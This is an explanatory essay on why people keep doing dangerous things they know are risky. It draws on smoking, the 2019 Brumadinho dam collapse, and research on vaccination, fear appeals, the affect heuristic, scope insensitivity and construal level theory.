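# Why knowing a risk does not stop people acting on it: risk perception, optimism bias and motivated reasoning in high-stakes technology

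## What it means to accept a risk and carry on

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how likely people think a harm is, how bad they think it would be, and how much it frightens them. People who rate a danger as serious often go on with the activity that causes it. Smokers do this, engineers and managers have done it at dams and launch sites, and some AI developers keep building a technology that they have said could lead to human extinction. Some explanations from psychologists, economists and philosophers locate a fault in the person's thinking or in the group around them. Others hold that a clear-headed person who believes in the danger can still have reason to go on. Choosing between these explanations first requires knowing what such a person believes and what acting on that belief would look like.

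### A smoker and a dam

Most smokers know at least the outline of the risk. *Geographical location cigarette risk perceptions* analyses answers from older adults in a large American survey, who said how far they agreed that smoking can cause lung cancer in smokers. About nine in ten of the current smokers living in cities agreed. They were aware of the danger, though they may not have known the odds.

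Many smokers would like to stop. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues used a national household survey to estimate that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. Of these, 67.7% wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried within the year, but only 8.8% had recently quit for at least six months. The answers are self-reported, and fewer than half of the people approached took part, but the gap between wanting to quit and succeeding is too wide for these limitations to matter much. The researchers attribute the gap largely to nicotine addiction. The third of smokers who did not want to quit need another explanation.

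An engineer might have to sign for a dam that her own calculations put below the required standard. In a similar real case, a dam holding back mining waste near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 272 people. Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) includes two unborn children in that count. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. Four months before the collapse, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV Süd, a German inspection company, had certified the dam as stable.

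In May 2018 one of the dam's inspectors wrote that the studies were nearly finished, "but everything points that it won't pass", according to internal emails printed in the BBC's *Brazil dam*. The worry was liquefaction, in which packed solid waste begins to move like a liquid. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) reports that TÜV Süd's own audit calculated a factor of safety of 1.09, assuming water could not drain out of the waste in time. The factor of safety is the strength of the dam divided by the load pushing it to slide, so at 1 the dam is on the point of failing. The summary adds that the water-pressure readings behind the calculation were unreliable, and that in a liquefaction the entire dam would fail at once.

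The BBC reports that, according to investigators, the inspectors worked around the failed standard by attaching conditions to the certificate. One condition was that there should be no explosions around the site, which would be difficult for a mine to meet. TÜV Süd had contracts worth €4 million with Vale at and around the site, and two other firms that refused to sign had lost the work. The survivors and relatives suing TÜV Süd cite messages from May 2018 in which, according to Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026), employees worried about losing Vale's business if they refused certification.

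None of this is a finding of guilt. Sixteen former employees of Vale and of the TÜV Süd subsidiary have been on trial in Brazil since February 2026, and Deutschlandfunk's *Brasilien* (2026) notes that they deny the charges. A civil court in Munich began hearing TÜV Süd's engineers on 2 December 2026 and will probably not rule until 2027. The company maintains that the dam was stable when it issued the certificates. But the emails do establish that people inside the firm had written about the danger months before the certificate went out.

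### Stating a probability, betting on it, fearing it

Saying that the engineer "accepted" the risk could mean that she stated a probability of failure, that she was ready to bet or make personal decisions based on that probability, or that she was afraid.

Subjective probability is the chance a person would give an event if asked for a number, or the chance implied by their bets. The two usually match, but they can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces the classic betting analysis to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In this analysis, a person's degree of belief in an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who says a dam has a 10% chance of failing, but would sell for two cents a ticket that pays $1 if it fails, is betting as if the chance were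 2% or less.

Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who in 1926 did most to found this way of thinking, saw that it could do without literal bets. Suppose a person is indifferent between a sure outcome A and a gamble that gives B if X is true and C if it is false. Writing u for how much each outcome is worth to them, their probability for X is

P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

For the engineer, let A be an ordinary office on the hill and let the gamble be a nicer office in the valley below the dam. Say that the valley office is worth 10,000 to her if the dam holds (B) and 0 if it fails (C), and that she finds the choice a toss-up when the hill office is worth 9,990. Then her probability that the dam holds is 9,990/10,000, or 0.999, and her probability that it fails is 0.001. Where she is willing to put her own desk is a better guide to her belief than anything she writes in a report.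 (At Brumadinho the mine's canteen stood below the dam, and workers had just sat down to lunch.)

The method works poorly for the largest dangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who placed a bet at the time of the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. We can learn little about his beliefs from the odds he took, because he could not have spent the winnings. The offices are a better test because they don't depend on a payout after the disaster, but they measure feeling as well as belief. An engineer who is terrified of being buried in mud might refuse an office in the valley at any price while sincerely calling the dam safe, and her colleague might put the chance of failure at one in a hundred and still eat in the canteen every day.

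The third sense is felt risk, the fear or unease that a danger causes, as opposed to the probability a person gives it. Perceived risk, the term psychologists use most, covers how likely and how bad a person judges a harm to be, whether or not that judgement frightens them.

A stated probability also needs a check, and the usual one is a base rate, which is how often an event happens in the relevant population or class of projects. Ramsey's example was that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome equals the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. The relevant class is harder to choose for dams. The engineer could count all dams, only those made of mining waste, or only mining-waste dams with a factor of safety near 1, and each count would give her a different figure. Counting fails altogether for an event that can happen only once, just as a single coin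 toss gives a frequency of either 0 or 1 whatever the coin's bias. There are no past human extinctions to count, so people who put a number on that danger are stating a subjective probability with no direct base rate. This makes their number easier to doubt, and also easier for them to hold without much conviction.

### Ignorance, denial, recklessness and weakness of will

Ignorance and denial can both look like accepting a risk and carrying on. A certifier who never ran the stability analysis has no belief to act against. Someone in outright denial has seen the evidence and rejects its conclusion, so they too are acting in line with what they say they believe when they carry on. People who affirm a danger in general show a milder form of denial when they play it down in their own work.

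Recklessness means knowingly taking a risk without good enough reason. Calling conduct reckless doesn't explain what caused it. Two engineers who sign the same certificate may be equally reckless, one because she feels no fear and the other because she thinks her manager is responsible.

The closest concept is weakness of will, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgement. Donald Davidson gave the best-known modern account of it in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains that, on his account, the weak-willed person judges that the reasons, all things considered, favour another action, but never concludes outright that the other action is better. Similarly, a detective may see that the evidence points to a suspect without yet concluding that he is guilty. Davidson held that weak-willed people do not contradict themselves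 but are irrational, because they break the principle that one should do what one judges best on all the available reasons.

Most philosophers since have found this too narrow. Michael Bratman's counterexample is Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine, says flatly that it would be best to abstain, and goes on drinking. Sam does seem to have reached the plain verdict. Richard Holton proposed that the central cases of weakness of will are failures to act on one's own intentions, as when a smoker resolves on Monday to stop and lights up on Tuesday. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) takes up his argument. R. M. Hare, writing before Davidson, had denied that there was anything to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his view that a person who says "I know I really ought to stop", and goes on, either cannot stop or does not truly think that they ought to. In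 the latter case, they may mean only that most people would say they ought to. Sam's case makes this hard to believe as a general theory, but Hare's suspicion is a fair one to bring to any public statement of concern that requires no sacrifice from the speaker.

On any of these definitions, weakness of will explains only some of the people who knowingly take risks. The smoker who longs to quit may well be weak-willed, if his addiction leaves him free enough for the term to apply. But an engineer who signs may think that signing is best overall, given her job, her firm's contracts and the chance that somebody else would sign if she did not. Her action then matches her judgement, so any mistake lies in what she based that judgement on.

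### An inequality for sorting the explanations

It helps to write those ingredients down. A person carries on with a dangerous activity when

b > f × r × d × L.

Here b is the person's benefit from carrying on, and L is the size of the harm if it happens. d is the probability of catastrophe if they carry on minus the probability if they stop. f, between 0 and 1, is how strongly they feel the harm, and r, also between 0 and 1, is the share of the harm they count as their own. All of these are the person's own estimates and weights, which may be far from the truth, and b and L must be in the same units. The inequality is a way to sort explanations, not a finding about how minds compute.

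Imagine a dam, simpler than the one at Brumadinho, whose collapse would kill all 1,000 people living downstream. The engineer's signature raises the chance of collapse by one in a thousand, so d = 0.001. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so her signature adds 0.001 × 1,000, or one expected death. If f and r were both 1, she would sign only for a benefit that she valued above a human life. But suppose she knows the danger only as a line in a spreadsheet, so that f is 0.1, and counts herself as one of ten people responsible, so that r is also 0.1. She then gives the death a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.01 of a death, and keeping a client could easily outweigh that even though she has judged every probability correctly.

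Because the terms multiply, a very low value for any one of them is enough for someone to carry on, and the fact that they do does not show which term was low. A smoker, by contrast, risks his own lungs, so r is close to 1, and stopping would make a real difference to his chances. The remaining explanations are a strong b, in the form of craving, or a weak f for an illness that may be decades off.

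People probably get d wrong more often than any other term, because it is easy to confuse with the overall chance of disaster. A dam may be very likely to fail while a given inspector's d is close to zero, if the owner would just find another inspector. The suit in Munich depends partly on whether a refusal to certify would have made a difference. The plaintiffs argue, in Último Segundo's account, that it would have led to evacuations, limits on operations and warnings to the public, and Brazilian rules do require a mine to stop using a dam that has no valid certificate. TÜV Süd replies that no one has conclusively shown a causal link between its certificate and the collapse. One reason to think d was small is that two firms had already refused to sign and lost the work, and the dam still got its certificate from TÜV Süd.

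The inequality also shows that an explanation of the dam case does not automatically apply to a catastrophe that would strike everyone. If eight billion people were at risk instead of 1,000 villagers, and nothing else changed, the expected harm would be eight million deaths. Even with f and r at 0.1, it would weigh as 80,000. To shrink it to the engineer's hundredth of a death, f × r would have to fall to about one in 800 million. If someone still carries on, either their feeling hardly grows with the number of victims, or they believe that d is minute, or they see an enormous benefit in going on.

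Each proposed explanation changes particular terms of the inequality. Weak feeling for abstract danger lowers f, because the person's estimate of the risk stays the same but they don't feel the fear that should go with it. Safe experience also lowers f, and it lowers the believed d through the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal the warning signs they first counted as violations of safety rules. Optimism bias, a systematic tendency to judge good outcomes more likely, or bad ones less likely, than the evidence warrants, makes the believed d smaller than the true one. Motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants to reach, lets b influence the estimates of d and L, so the more a person stands to gain, the safer the action looks. Shared denial lowers the same two estimates because members of a group take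 each other's calm as evidence of safety. Diffusion of responsibility, the weakening of each person's sense of responsibility as more people are involved, lowers r.

The inequality can hold without any bias if b really is large or d really is small. The race argument holds that a less careful rival would go ahead anyway, so d may even be negative. In that case, the inequality holds even for someone who gains nothing from carrying on.

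## How much believing in a risk changes what people do

People who believe in a danger are more likely to act against it than people who don't, but the difference is modest. Most of the measurements come from health psychology, and many concern vaccination. Vaccination is a good test of this because an injection is a single act aimed at a single danger.

### Perceived risk and vaccination

Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Risk Perception and Health Behavior*, combined the results of 34 studies, mostly about influenza, with a total of 15,988 adults. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Getting vaccinated had an average correlation of 0.26 with how likely people thought they were to catch the illness, across 12 studies, and 0.16 with how serious they thought it would be, across 32 studies.

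The studies with the best questions about likelihood found an average correlation of 0.28 between perceived risk and vaccination. To show what this means, the researchers used a hypothetical population in which half the people get vaccinated and half rate their risk as high. In that population, 64 of every 100 people who rate their risk as high get the vaccine, compared with 36 of every 100 who rate it as low. Belief makes a real difference in this example, but more than a third of the people who see a high risk still don't get vaccinated.

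Twenty-eight of the 34 studies asked about beliefs and vaccination at the same time, which makes their correlations easy to misread. In *Correct and Incorrect Interpretations of Correlations Between Risk Perceptions and Risk Behaviors*, Weinstein and Nicolich (1993) pointed out that investigators were using such correlations to answer two different questions: whether people judge their own risk accurately, and whether seeing a high risk makes them take precautions. A woman who fears influenza might get the injection and then tell an interviewer that she is unlikely to catch it. She is right, and she got the injection because she was afraid, but in the data she appears to have taken a precaution against a risk she thought was low. Brewer and colleagues therefore excluded studies with this design if they had asked people about their own chance of illness without adding "if you don't get vaccinated".

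*Risk Perceptions and Their Relation to Risk Behavior* (Brewer, Weinstein and colleagues, 2004) shows that believing in a risk can lead people to act, and that acting can then lower their belief in the risk. In spring 1999, soon after a vaccine against Lyme disease came out, the researchers interviewed unvaccinated homeowners in three American counties where ticks often spread the disease. They interviewed 745 of them again eighteen months later. Of those who had first said they would probably get Lyme disease without the vaccine, 10% had since had at least one injection, compared with 2% of those who had thought it unlikely. But by then only 22% of the vaccinated people expected to get the disease, compared with 40% of the unvaccinated. The second interviews alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that fear of Lyme disease makes people less likely to get vaccinated.

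Only 46 people got vaccinated, so the percentages are rough, but nine in ten of the people who expected to catch the disease had not had a single injection a year and a half later. A follow-up study also does not prove that the belief led to the vaccination, because something else could have caused both, such as a doctor who warned patients and offered them the vaccine.

### Experiments that raise perceived risk

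Experiments avoid this problem by changing the belief and seeing what people then do. Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, collected experiments in which researchers had made one group more concerned about a risk than a control group. Concern here included how likely and how bad people thought the harm was, their fear of it, and the emotions they expected to feel later.

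Greater concern changed average intentions by 0.31 standard deviations, over 217 comparisons, and average behaviour by 0.23, over 93. The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups' averages is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

For two groups of equal size, a standardised difference s corresponds to a correlation of

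s / √(s² + 4).

For 0.23 this comes to 0.11. If half of all people act, as in the vaccination example, about 56 of every 100 people in the concerned group act, compared with 44 in the control group. The extra concern changes what roughly one person in nine does. This gap is less than half the one in the vaccination surveys. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because people's existing beliefs may differ by much more than an experimenter can produce in a laboratory session.

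Even 0.23 overstates what a warning achieves, because Sheeran, Harris and Epton counted only experiments in which concern had gone up. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* pools randomised trials of messages about vaccine-preventable diseases, including trials in which the message did not raise concern. The messages raised perceived risk by 0.16, and their effects on intentions (0.14) and vaccination (0.04) were too small to tell apart from zero. Brewer and co-authors (2018) reviewed the vaccination research and called the search for ways to change people's thoughts and feelings "a work in progress". They had more confidence in measures such as reminders and requirements.

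Warnings often fail, then, because they don't make people believe in the danger any more than before. A dam inspector who has written that the dam won't pass already believes in the danger. The figure of 0.23 is therefore a better guide to what she will do, though it is still small.

### From intention to action

Some of the effect of believing in a risk is lost between intending to act and acting. Intentions predict behaviour better than perceived risk does. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour across 422 studies. But when researchers change people's intentions, behaviour changes less. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) covers 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, intentions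 changed by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. Converted as before, a treatment that gets 31 more people in every 100 to intend something gets about 18 more to do it. McDermott (2016) contrasts this result with a later, less favourable meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau.

The gap comes mainly from people who mean to act and don't, whom psychologists call inclined abstainers. Sheeran and Webb describe several obstacles. Some people forget. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young people failed to do something they had intended to do five seconds earlier, and 24% failed when their attention was divided. Others miss the opportunity, have second thoughts, or avoid checking their progress because the result might be unflattering. Patients who were worried about an upcoming psychotherapy appointment were also more likely to miss it, even if they firmly intended to go.

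They found that when people intend to do something because it fits the kind of person they want to be, they are less likely to do it once others notice the intention, apparently because they feel they already are that kind of person. This may matter for people who speak publicly about a danger. An engineer known for worrying about safety might feel, for the same reason, that she has done her part.

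All this explains how an engineer can resolve to refuse a certificate and then sign it. But many people who carry on with something dangerous never resolve to stop, and we still need to explain why believing in the danger did not lead them to.

### Threat and efficacy

One likely reason is that they see nothing useful to do. Efficacy means believing both that an action would prevent the harm (response efficacy) and that one is able to carry it out (self-efficacy). Sheeran, Harris and Epton found that experiments which raised both beliefs along with concern had effects of 0.98 on intentions and 0.45 on behaviour. The latter is about twice concern's overall effect on behaviour. Concern also had more effect when the action was less burdensome.

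Kim Witte, a communication researcher, built the extended parallel process model around efficacy in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. According to her *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), a person who receives a warning first judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. Her example is radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials said that 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and the problem fairly easy to fix, but few people responded, because they thought their own homes were safer than average and didn't realise how serious radon was.

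If the threat does seem serious, the person becomes afraid, and the more serious it seems, the more strongly they respond. How they respond depends on whether efficacy seems greater than the threat. If it does, they try to control the danger. Someone who thinks they are at risk of skin cancer, and that sunscreen would prevent it, puts on sunscreen. Once the threat seems greater than anything they could do about it, they try to control their fear instead. They may refuse to think about skin cancer, which Witte calls defensive avoidance, or they may play down the danger or reject the warning as manipulative.

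It follows that a more frightening message can do less good. If efficacy is moderate, people should take more precautions as the threat grows, until it reaches a critical point and they give up. If efficacy is close to zero, they should turn to defensive avoidance as soon as they feel threatened.

*Threatening communication*, by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, tested the theory using only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, which left six. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. *Appealing to Fear*, by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), covered 248 samples and 27,372 people, and counted attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 in the intended direction. Messages that left out efficacy worked less well but did not backfire, and the most frightening messages did no worse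 than moderate ones.

The individual experiments vary enough to support almost any view. Tannenbaum and colleagues list one by Wong and Cappella in which a threatening message had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81), with almost 280 people in each comparison. In an experiment by Self and Rogers, the low-efficacy message moved people away from the advice (−0.55), but that comparison had only 42 people. Ordoñana and colleagues found about the same effect with an efficacy message (0.52) as without one (0.59), again in small groups.

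These results are good evidence that a warning has less effect on people when it comes without a workable remedy, but they do little to show that such a warning usually drives people into denial. Only 71 of Tannenbaum's 248 studies measured fear, so Witte's account of people managing their fear rests largely on inference.

Even so, the model remains popular. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* counts almost three times as many studies based on it as on protection motivation theory, which it extends. *Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging*, a more recent paper, applies it to industrial chemicals in drinking water. In *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, students' opinions of the vaccine predicted their intentions better than the emotions they went through during a message. This finding fits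 what the model says about efficacy better than what it says about fear.

### Dangers to other people

Almost all of this research is about people who would suffer the harm themselves and could prevent it on their own. In the inequality b > f × r × d × L, someone deciding about a flu injection has an r near 1 because the illness would be theirs, a fairly large d because the vaccine works, and a small b because they gain little by going without. Belief should influence their decision about as much as it ever does, but the effects are still modest. An engineer asked to certify a dam has a smaller r, an uncertain d and a large b, so her belief in the danger probably affects her decision less, although none of these meta-analyses measured a case like hers.

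In the vaccination data, the correlation between perceived likelihood and vaccination was 0.42 among people who were sick or at high risk, 0.23 among healthy adults, and 0.07 among medical staff. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the staff may have wanted to protect their patients, or that their employers may have required the vaccine. If so, professionals may act for reasons that have little to do with their own danger. We can't tell from the surveys whether believing in a danger to patients would have influenced the staff more.

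Efficacy is also harder to judge when a danger is shared. Witte listed reactor accidents and fallout from nuclear weapons as high-threat, low-efficacy hazards. She expected people living next to a reactor to deny the risk, ignore it or protest angrily, and she classed the protests as a way of controlling fear. But a resident acting alone can do almost nothing about a reactor, and protesting with others is a reasonable attempt to control the danger. A poll she quotes, taken near two French nuclear sites after the Chernobyl accident, also fits badly with avoidance, because most people were looking for a remedy. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, but 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% asked about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation.

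A belief that one's efficacy is low can also be accurate. For a shared danger, a person's belief about whether their action would work is close to their estimate of d, the difference made. An engineer who says that refusing to certify a dam would achieve nothing may be protecting herself from fear, or she may be right that another firm would sign. She carries on in both cases, but only fear gives her a reason to change her mind about the dam's safety. To tell the cases apart, one could ask her how likely the dam is to collapse if certified, tell her that a rival is ready to certify it, and ask again. The news has no bearing on the dam's strength, so if her estimate falls, she is probably managing her fear.

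## Risk known as a number and risk felt as danger

An engineer who lowers her estimate of a danger because she can do nothing about it has felt some fear, but many people who carry on with something dangerous seem to feel very little. They state a probability that ought to alarm them and continue working. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) proposed an explanation of how people's fear of a risk can differ from their estimate of it.

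They hypothesize that people judge a risk and feel it at the same time, and that each response influences the other. But the feeling also depends on things that barely affect the judgement, such as how easily the person can picture the harm, how soon it might come, and what has happened to them before. When the two conflict, the person often acts on the feeling. In the inequality b > f × r × d × L, f would then differ from one danger to another, and could change from day to day while the person's estimate of the danger stayed the same.

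### Fear, probability and time

The clearest evidence that fear depends little on probability comes from electric-shock experiments, most of them from around 1970. Volunteers knew how strong a shock might be and how likely they were to get it, and experimenters measured their heart rate and sweating during the countdown to it. Expecting a stronger shock caused more arousal, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people react to a mental image of the harm, which is much the same whatever the odds.

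They also describe an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people the most they would pay to avoid losing $20 and to avoid a short, painful shock. For the $20 loss, the answers rose from $1 when the chance was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, they rose only from $7 to $10. If people weighed probability in proportion, someone who would pay $10 to avoid a nearly certain shock would pay about ten cents to avoid a 1% chance of it, but these people offered about seventy times as much.

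This result suggests that people should find even a 1% chance of catastrophe terrifying, which is a problem for the hypothesis that they stay calm because their feelings about it are weak. The hypothesis could still be right if those who stay calm cannot picture the catastrophe. That is plausible for many dangers, but the hypothesis then fits panic and indifference equally well. Researchers can use it to predict which to expect only if they first measure how vivid the danger is to the people concerned.

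Insurance decisions give some independent evidence on the effect of vividness. In one study, people would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from "all possible causes", although the second policy covers everything in the first. Flood insurance is hard to sell even when heavily subsidised. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy cover, even after researchers allow for how likely people think another disaster is. That experience may also have taught them how much damage a disaster does, though, which would raise their L as well as their f.

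Fear also grows as a danger approaches. Breznitz told volunteers that a strong shock would come in 3, 6 or 12 minutes, and those with 12 minutes to wait had the lowest average heart rate. Welch offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed, but six of them backed out on the day. None of the 49 who had refused changed their minds.

In a second version, Welch showed half the students two minutes of *The Shining*, a horror film, before they decided whether to tell a joke. Only 6% of them agreed, compared with 33% of the others. The film contained no information about how the class would receive a joke, so fear itself probably made the difference, though each group had only about 30 people. Nobody can infer from these experiments alone that delays of years work like delays of minutes and days, but if they do, people commit to dangerous projects when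 they are least afraid.

Most of these volunteers faced a risk to themselves. Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman found that anxious people made more cautious choices than calm people when choosing for themselves, but not when choosing for a hypothetical other person. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine being in a taxi with a drunk driver. The students rated their own worry at 3.71 on a scale from 0 to 5 and the average student's at 3.16, and they thought themselves more likely than the average student to get out. A dam inspector who lives well away from the valley is deciding for people she has never met, so even if she is an anxious person, that may do little to make her more cautious on their behalf.

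### Liking a technology and judging its risk

Feelings can also change how risky people judge something to be. The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky or useful something is by how good or bad they feel about it. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) used it to explain why people who rate an activity as high in risk tend to rate it as low in benefit. This pattern is puzzling because risk and benefit tend to go together in the world, since societies usually ban activities that are both dangerous and useless.

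In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic asked Americans to rate the risks and benefits of various hazards. People who liked an activity judged its risk low and its benefit high, and people who disliked it did the reverse. A more mundane explanation for these ratings than liking or disliking may be that people asked about risk subtracted the benefits and reported what was left.

Finucane and colleagues reasoned that people in a hurry have less time to weigh risks against benefits and should rely more on their feelings. They had 54 Australian psychology students rate 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants, for risk and for benefit to society. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The others had no time limit.

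For each item, the researchers then calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. The average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. They also correlated each student's own ratings across the items, and these correlations averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference between those two averages fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a test that counted only differences in the predicted direction. With so few students, the experiment suggests but does not establish that time pressure strengthens the inverse link between risk and benefit ratings.

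Their other experiment changed what 219 American students knew about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. The students rated the risks and benefits of each, read a short text about only its risks or only its benefits, and rated it again. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text described no benefits.

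Results varied a lot around these averages. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23%, and did not change in the rest.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with better statistics and a much larger sample of 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four predictions held. Texts about high risk lowered ratings of benefit by about one point, texts about low risk raised them by 0.74, and texts about high benefit lowered ratings of risk by 0.62. Contrary to the fourth prediction, texts about low benefit did not raise ratings of risk.

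Efendic and colleagues note that neither they nor the original researchers showed that feeling was the cause. People may instead hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", and keep their answers consistent. The two experiments do show that people who learn that a technology is useful tend to think it safer, even when they have learned nothing about its safety.

This matters for people who build dangerous things, since most engineers presumably like what they build and know its uses in detail. Liking the technology is enough to lower their believed d and raise b, even if they don't have the wish for it to be safe that motivated reasoning would require. But the affect heuristic explains why people put the risk too low better than it explains why some state a high risk and carry on, unless those people would have stated an even higher number had they liked the work less.

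### More victims, hardly more feeling

Someone who judges the probability of a harm correctly may still fail to respond to its size. Scope insensitivity is the tendency for people's concern to grow much more slowly than the number of victims, or not at all. In the best-known experiment, from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migratory birds drowning in oil ponds. One group was told the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

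A hundredfold increase in birds thus raised the answers by a tenth. Suppose that concern for people grew at the same rate, so that the felt harm became 1.1 times as large with every hundredfold increase in victims. The world's 8 billion people are 8 million times as many as a village of 1,000, but the felt harm would be only about 1.4 times as large. In the earlier dam example, f × r had to fall to about one in 800 million before the engineer would treat a danger to everyone as lightly as a danger to the village. It would be absurd to apply such a discount on purpose, but it is almost exactly what would result if a person had the same feeling about "many people die" whatever the number.

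Nobody should take the 1.4 literally, partly because willingness to pay is a poor measure of concern. Someone with $80 to spare for wildlife cannot offer $8,000, however much she cares. No one collected the money, so the answers may express an attitude more than a price. Loewenstein and colleagues cite work by Daniel Kahneman and others, who interpret such valuations as gut feelings about the subject. The economist Michael Hanemann objected more specifically that the survey also described the birds as shares of the whole population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so a respondent who attended to the percentages would have seen three small numbers.

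Paul Slovic, a psychologist who spent decades studying perceived risk, uses the term "psychic numbing" for the failure to respond to mass death. He and his colleagues tested it with a hypothetical grant, so that household budgets would not limit people's answers. Participants imagined running a foundation with $10 million to give to medical research, and said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve the grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The same grant had to save about eleven times as many lives before people thought it well spent, apparently because they looked at the share of victims saved.

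Some of this may be sensible, since a foundation might expect more from research on a common disease. But a life is not worth less because it belongs to a larger group, and the answers can't be explained by limits on the respondents' own spending. Together, the two experiments are fair evidence that concern grows far more slowly than the number of victims, but weaker evidence about how little someone feels when everyone would be a victim.

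Human extinction raises a further question about what belongs in L. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

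In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and British students, think about human extinction. Participants thought extinction should be prevented, but they did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly caused it. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and think less about what would be lost later. Participants did find extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future.

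These answers show a disagreement with Parfit about what to count, not numbing. If only people now alive count, a catastrophe that kills all of them is just slightly worse than one that kills nearly all. Many respondents changed their answer when the researchers described a future worth having. Leaving future generations out of L makes extinction look less bad than Parfit thought it was, but L still includes 8 billion deaths. Those deaths would outweigh almost any private benefit for a person who felt them in proportion to their number.

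### Do people think about distant dangers more abstractly?

A popular explanation for why people feel little about remote catastrophes is that they think about remote things abstractly. According to construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, we think more abstractly about things that are further away in time or space, less likely, or happening to people less close to us. For example, we think of a wedding as a celebration of love when it is a year away, but think about shoes and taxis the day before. A catastrophe that is decades away, unlikely and mostly a threat to strangers would be distant in all these ways.

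Hundreds of experiments seemed to support the theory, but most were small. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory's basic claim with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants read a list of everyday actions and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. Locking a door, for example, can be described as putting a key in the lock or as securing the house. Each person imagined the actions as either near or distant in one respect, such as happening tomorrow or next year.

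| Kind of distance | Effect in 2026 (standard deviations) | Effect in the original study |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Place | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Social distance | −0.27 | no direct original |
| Likelihood | 0.03 | no direct original |

Only time had an effect in the predicted direction that chance would not easily explain, and it was small, at about a third of one extra abstract choice in a list of 19. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, because people preferred flattering descriptions of those close to them and the abstract descriptions sounded more flattering. That effect disappeared once Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how flattering the descriptions were. The result for likelihood is the most relevant to catastrophes, and it gives no reason to think that people picture an event more abstractly because it is improbable.

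*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply from defenders of the theory, attributes the failure to inattentive participants, people answering in a non-native language, poor translations, and confusing or weak manipulations of distance. It also includes a reanalysis of some of the data and a new study, both of which show an effect of distance in time. Calderon and colleagues' results at least partly answer the complaint about inattention. When they removed everyone who had misunderstood the instructions, the effect of time stayed at 0.08, though they could no longer rule out an effect of zero.

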